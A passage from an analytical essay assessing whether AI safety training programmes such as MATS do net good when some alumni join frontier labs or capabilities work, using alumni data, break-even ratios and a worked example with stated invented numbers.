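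80,000 Hours is cautious about this argument, saying that the wish to influence a lab's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. Some of the people it consulted warned that social pressure from colleagues could instead wear down a recruit's concerns. It also advises employees to spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. This is sensible advice for a safety researcher, but a recruit who follows it in a capabilities job has to help the lab build more powerful models before their criticism carries that weight.

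There is some evidence that staff can change a company's behaviour. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reported that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". That example concerned politics, however, and the Superalignment team's experience is more relevant. The team had a public promise of computing power and senior people to argue for it, but several of those senior people resigned, citing a lack of support.

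Ellen is most open to the argument that lab employees can become whistleblowers. As Shiller pointed out, only employees can do this, and even if they fail to prevent a disaster, they can leave a record of their concerns. Ellen suggested that they could already expose the underpayment of data workers, or a lab's failure to test its models for all the uses it promotes. He urged them not to wait for clear signs of extinction risk, because by then it would be too late. He recommended finding a lawyer experienced in protecting whistleblowers before collecting any evidence.

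This only helps if some employees are willing and free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements. 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases complaining, whistleblowing or resigning will make no difference, and could backfire. The benefit of having insiders probably comes from a small number of people with access to important information and the nerve to use it. Most new graduates of training programmes won't become one of these people, though some might.

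### Models, computing power and career capital

Labs can also offer safety researchers stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would find elsewhere. Ellen saw little value in this access because he doubted that general safety methods could keep up. At most, he wrote, researchers might discover bad practices or legal violations and leak them. His answer depends on his pessimism about the research, so anyone who expects safety research to achieve something should count access to the best models as an advantage. But employees do not automatically get to use a lab's resources, as the Superalignment team found.

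Hilton's case for non-safety roles centred on career capital. 80,000 Hours still argues that it can matter more than direct impact for people early in their careers, who have less to contribute now and more years to use what they learn. Ellen asked whether building career capital meant seeking prestige and connections as a "power move" instead of improving safety. That is a fair worry about people's motives, but it does not show that the skills and contacts are useless later.

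80,000 Hours gives two examples of people who worked at a lab and then moved on. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Both worked on policy and governance, so their careers are weak evidence for taking a job in product or engineering. They are also hand-picked successes. 80,000 Hours does not say how many people joined a lab intending to move on and then stayed, though it warns that pay packages often reward staying and that some people leave later than they think they should.

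An anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours argued that taking a capabilities job temporarily does very little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. The adviser thought this harm would be much smaller than the benefit to safety from what that person learned. The calculation counts every author equally, but an engineer training OpenAI's largest models probably does more to advance the frontier than a typical conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical choices. It generally recommends building career capital somewhere less harmful, but doesn't rule out capabilities jobs completely.

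Time is also a problem for this strategy. 80,000 Hours said in July 2026 that it was "quite plausible" that AI would transform the world within five years. It still sees value in career capital, since it lists junior jobs in other fields for the skills they teach. But someone who spends three of those five years on a lab's product team would have only two left to use the experience for safety, and would have helped the lab move faster.

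## How many safety hires would offset a capabilities hire

80,000 Hours judges lab jobs role by role, whereas MATS defends its record as a whole. MATS accepts that some of its graduates may go into capabilities work, but argues that many more go into safety work, where each person makes a bigger difference. The strength of this defence depends partly on the break-even ratio, the number of capabilities hires whose harm would cancel the benefit of one safety hire.

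### The argument from neglect

Ryan Kidd, then MATS's co-executive director and now its chief executive, responded to critics in May 2023 in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. The critics had complained that AI safety programmes were growing the field too fast and encouraging talented people who would end up advancing capabilities. MATS estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that safety had more "low-hanging fruit", and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation".

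When few people work on a problem, a newcomer is more likely to find an important question that nobody has started on. Kidd estimates that the whole AI safety field has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so the premise that safety is neglected is hard to dispute.

Kidd also doubted that MATS was bringing many new people into AI. The typical scholar was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels, asked applicants to know the subject, and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers.

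A reader told MATS to stop worrying about drawing people into AI, since everyone ambitious already knew it was the field to join. MATS disagreed because the access it offered to scientists at the labs might attract people with no interest in reducing AI risk, and training them could speed up their capabilities work. It also did not want to help people found "AI safety" projects that made AI easier to sell without making it less dangerous. Ellen has a similar worry about AI Safety Camp's alumni.

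The word "typical" is the weak point in the 2023 estimate. MATS selects for ability and gives its scholars mentors from the labs, so those who go into capabilities work may do something much more consequential than image generation. The two survey respondents who work on pretraining at Anthropic are examples. The same selection should also make MATS's safety researchers better than average, so the ratio for MATS alumni could be higher or lower than 5 to 10.

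### A pool of 11,000 researchers

Readers discussed the subject again in March 2026, in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. One asked how much field-building leads people into capabilities work and so brings dangerous AI closer. Another answered with Kidd's argument and an example with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter called this "much better", even though half the graduates would have gone into capabilities.

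All of this improvement comes from the 500 safety researchers. If MATS had added only them, the ratio would have been 6.7:1, so the other 500 made it slightly worse. The example also assumes that the ratio matters, rather than the total amount of capabilities work.

That assumption is defensible. Suppose dangerous AI takes 50,000 researcher-years of capabilities work to build. The original 10,000 capabilities researchers would finish in five years, and the 1,000 safety researchers would do 5,000 researcher-years of work in that time. Adding the 1,000 graduates makes dangerous AI arrive almost three months sooner, but it also raises the safety work done by then to about 7,100 researcher-years. If the chance of a good outcome depends on how much safety work researchers finish in time, the programme has helped.

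But some safety work needs time more than people. One experiment may have to wait for the results of another, and training more researchers does not make a legislature pass a law faster. For someone who wants governments to halt or slow AI, losing three months could matter more than gaining 2,100 researcher-years. MATS acknowledged part of this in 2023. It said it was trying to get as much safety research done in parallel as was prudent, and thought slower, step-by-step research would make more sense if advanced AI were further away. In a forum discussion of a similar model, one critic objected that 100 capabilities researchers might cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers had worked out how to prevent it.

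The labs' growth makes a few hundred graduates look less important. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that warned against mass movement building because it would dilute the field's quality. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. This is good evidence that limiting safety training did not slow the labs' growth, but it doesn't show that graduates with rare skills have little effect once a lab hires them.

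### From 10 to 100

A MATS representative commented in the 2026 discussion. This was probably Kidd, since the comment revises the earlier estimate with the words "I now think". The new estimate was that one safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, though the representative added that 10 "isn't crazy". The representative gave no calculation for either number.

If only the ratio between the two groups matters, and researchers within each group are equally productive, the break-even ratio equals the existing ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. In the pool of 11,000, that ratio would be 10. With a safety field of 2,000 to 4,000 people, a ratio of 100 would require 200,000 to 400,000 capabilities researchers. An estimate of 100 could still be right if most capabilities researchers do little to advance the frontier, but then it would apply even less to someone who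 joins a pretraining team.

The same comment gave MATS's split between safety and capabilities roles as 8:1, which means 12 or 13 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. That is higher than the figure of about 3 per 100 that the other commenter had taken from the 2024 alumni survey.

MATS had trained 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026. With about 80% of them in safety and a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 8:1, that implies roughly 360 people in safety, 45 in capabilities and 45 doing something else. Over about eight cohorts, that is five or six capabilities researchers per cohort, slightly more than the number Kidd considered very unlikely in 2023. Later cohorts were larger, so the share may not have risen, but Kidd's early confidence looks misplaced.

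Even so, 8:1 is far better than any of MATS's break-even ratios require. At the lowest estimate, one safety hire offsets five capabilities hires, so eight would offset 40, and MATS has produced one capabilities hire for every eight safety hires. The total would be negative only if a capabilities hire did more than eight times as much harm as a safety hire does good. Choosing an estimate of 10 or 100 therefore doesn't change whether the total is positive, provided that all eight safety hires do good, but Ellen objects that those at the labs don't.

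### A worked example with lab safety jobs

The calculation can include Ellen's objection by giving safety jobs at the labs a negative value. Apart from the 8:1 split, all the numbers here are invented. Of 100 alumni, 11 do capabilities work and 89 do safety work, 30 of them inside labs. Each safety hire outside the labs is worth +1. Each capabilities hire is worth −0.1, which corresponds to a break-even ratio of 10. Each lab safety hire is worth −*k*, where *k* is the amount of harm. The total is then:

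59 − 1.1 − 30*k*

The total turns negative only if *k* exceeds about 1.93, that is, if a safety researcher at a lab does nearly twice as much harm as one elsewhere does good. If *k* is 0.5, all 30 lab safety hires are failures, but the total is still +42.9. Ellen could therefore be right that lab hires are not successes even if the programme does good overall.

Ellen would also have to reject more than MATS's view that lab safety work does good. On these numbers, a harm of 1.93 equals the harm from 19 capabilities hires. It is hard to see how one safety recruit could do that much damage, especially if Cotton-Barratt is right that a single person barely affects a lab's reputation. His case against the whole programme would be much stronger if capabilities hires were also more harmful than MATS thinks.

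Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Harm per lab safety hire (*k*) that cancels the programme's benefit |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.93 |
| Break-even ratio of 100 | 1.96 |
| Break-even ratio of 1 | 1.60 |
| 80 in safety (30 at labs), 10 in capabilities, 10 elsewhere and worth 0 | 1.63 |
| Safety hires outside the labs worth only +0.5 | 0.95 |
| 60 of the 89 safety hires at labs | 0.47 |

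Raising the break-even ratio from 10 to 100 changes almost nothing. Doubling the number of safety hires at labs cuts the threshold by about three-quarters, but MATS's published figures don't show how many such hires there are.

These values should also measure what the programme changed, rather than everything its alumni go on to do. Kidd says MATS emphasises speeding up researchers' careers more than converting people to the field, so it deserves only part of the credit for many of its safety hires. If it had the same proportional effect on every group, the total would shrink but the thresholds in the table would stay the same. The thresholds would change if MATS mainly helped people get into labs and made little difference to those working elsewhere. One alumnus told MATS that without the programme they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and that they were less than 70%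 sure the change was for the better.

A positive total doesn't make lab placements a good idea. With *k* at 0.5, moving all 30 lab safety hires to equally useful jobs elsewhere would raise the total by 45 points, and some of them may be able to move. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on a podcast that MATS sponsors, Kidd said that much excellent interpretability research (work on what happens inside a model) uses models weaker than the labs' best. He thought that research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones depended more on frontier models. A programme could therefore steer many graduates away from the labs without ruining their research, if employers elsewhere had the money to hire them.

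### Counting alumni across nine programmes

Christopher Clay has gathered better evidence on where graduates go by analysing the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships. MATS is the largest, with 218 people. The others include GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, and the Tarbell fellowship for journalists. In a comment, Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows (4.5%) were at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team.

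Clay used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition, described this judgement as "eyeballing it a bit", and told readers to treat the results as a rough guide. The 4.5% figure is still useful because it came from someone outside the programmes and doesn't depend on alumni choosing to answer a survey.

Clay's figure is less than half the share in capabilities that MATS's figures imply, but the two measure different things. Clay's covers governance and journalism fellows, who are less likely to become engineers. It leaves out capabilities jobs at companies other than the frontier labs, and might include lab policy or security staff whom MATS would count under safety. A low figure across nine programmes is therefore compatible with a higher one at MATS.

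Clay gave the estimate because a reader had asked what proportion of fellows worked for frontier labs, at which labs and in which roles. The reader called this the "biggest unanswered" question. After seeing the 4.5% figure, the reader still wanted a breakdown by company and by whether the work was on safety, and pointed out that even a breakdown would not show what the fellows would have done otherwise. Clay offered to go back to the data.

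Clay excluded fellows on the labs' safety teams, but testing Ellen's case requires their number. Adding it would show whether 30 in 100 is close to the true figure for MATS. Clay has offered to share the dataset with organisations in the field on request, so someone else could do the count.

Programmes also share alumni. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. If one of those nine now works at OpenAI, a donor who agrees with Ellen would have to decide how much of the harm to assign to each programme.

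### Does field-building have to answer for the labs?

No alumni survey measures what may be the largest harm from field-building, the creation of the frontier labs themselves. Another participant in the March 2026 discussion argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks. The commenter wrote that counting them would probably make field-building "strongly net negative to date", but that it wasn't clear they should count.

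Habryka found this conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The field has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to it when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

Bergal largely agreed. She believed the world would be worse off without the movement because it would face the same dangers "more blindly". She doubted that the labs' early start had taken away much time that the world would have used well. She also pointed out that AI now attracts enormous interest and money from outside the movement, so new programmes can speed it up far less than the early ones may have done. She expected most programmes to contribute much more to safety than to capabilities.

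Bergal has a professional stake in this, since her team funds MATS and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. But she acknowledges in her essay that field-building can do harm, for example by giving power to people who make the field worse, and she describes Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes as a substantial harm. She calls her positive verdict a personal best guess.

Her argument about the future is stronger. A graduate who joins a company with thousands of employees cannot speed up AI as much as the company's founders. Her argument about the past depends on what would have happened if the movement had never existed, which nobody can check. The founding of the labs is also of little use to donors evaluating MATS, which started in late 2021, when all three labs already existed.

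Habryka's rule about counting evenly does apply to MATS, however. MATS tells applicants that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and the founder of Apollo Research says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If MATS takes credit for organisations its alumni start, it should also accept some responsibility for any that turn out to be harmful.

Habryka was mainly concerned that some field-building undermines the rest. He thought he could predict which programmes would be very good and which very bad. When another reader asked how, he said his best short test was whether a programme mostly sends people where incentives favour "building more powerful AI systems" or gaining personal power, rather than where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. He warned that no one-sentence test could capture his whole view.

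Habryka's test depends on the employer's incentives as well as the job. Under it, the 30 lab safety hires in the worked example would probably count as worrying, along with the 11 in capabilities, leaving 59 who would not. Bergal classifies people differently, and her examples of people doing high-impact work include Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, an alignment researcher whom several people persuaded to join OpenAI. Habryka's test is a useful warning about how jobs may change people, but it predicts their behaviour from their surroundings, so evidence of what Nanda, Wu and others achieved at the labs should count for more.

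### Disputes about facts and about labels

Better records could settle some of these disagreements, such as those over how many alumni work at each lab, what they do there, and how many later move into capabilities. Others depend on facts that are much harder to observe. Nobody knows how much one engineer speeds up a lab, whether the labs would have appeared without the AI safety movement, or whether a few more months would lead to better laws.

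Some work contributes to both safety and capabilities, and more data won't settle how to classify it. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He said people often compare capabilities to a plane's engine and safety to its steering, but once RLHF had improved the steering, more people wanted to fly and companies wanted a faster engine. He was undecided about whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it. The programme he heads reports an 8:1 split, which can describe what alumni's jobs are for but can't separate the effects of their work in the same way.

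One commenter in the 2026 discussion suggested counting people who develop certain alignment methods as "going into capabilities". These methods keep today's models under control but never lead to methods that would work on far more intelligent ones, and the commenter feared they might mainly speed up capabilities. Most of MATS seemed to the commenter too focused on this kind of work, though that was "not obviously a mistake".

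Relabelling jobs changes the 8:1 ratio immediately, but a critic would have to relabel most of the safety jobs to change the verdict. Suppose every safety hire in the worked example, including those at labs, starts at +1, and the critic reclassifies some as capabilities hires at −0.1 each. The total would turn negative only after 80 of the 89 had been reclassified. To condemn the programme with fewer, the critic would also have to show that capabilities hires do more harm than MATS believes, which is a factual claim.

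Ellen's disagreement with MATS is mostly factual too. He can accept that someone at Anthropic does safety work and still believe that the work increases the risk. Resolving this would require evidence of what the lab did differently because that person was there, not a more accurate job title.
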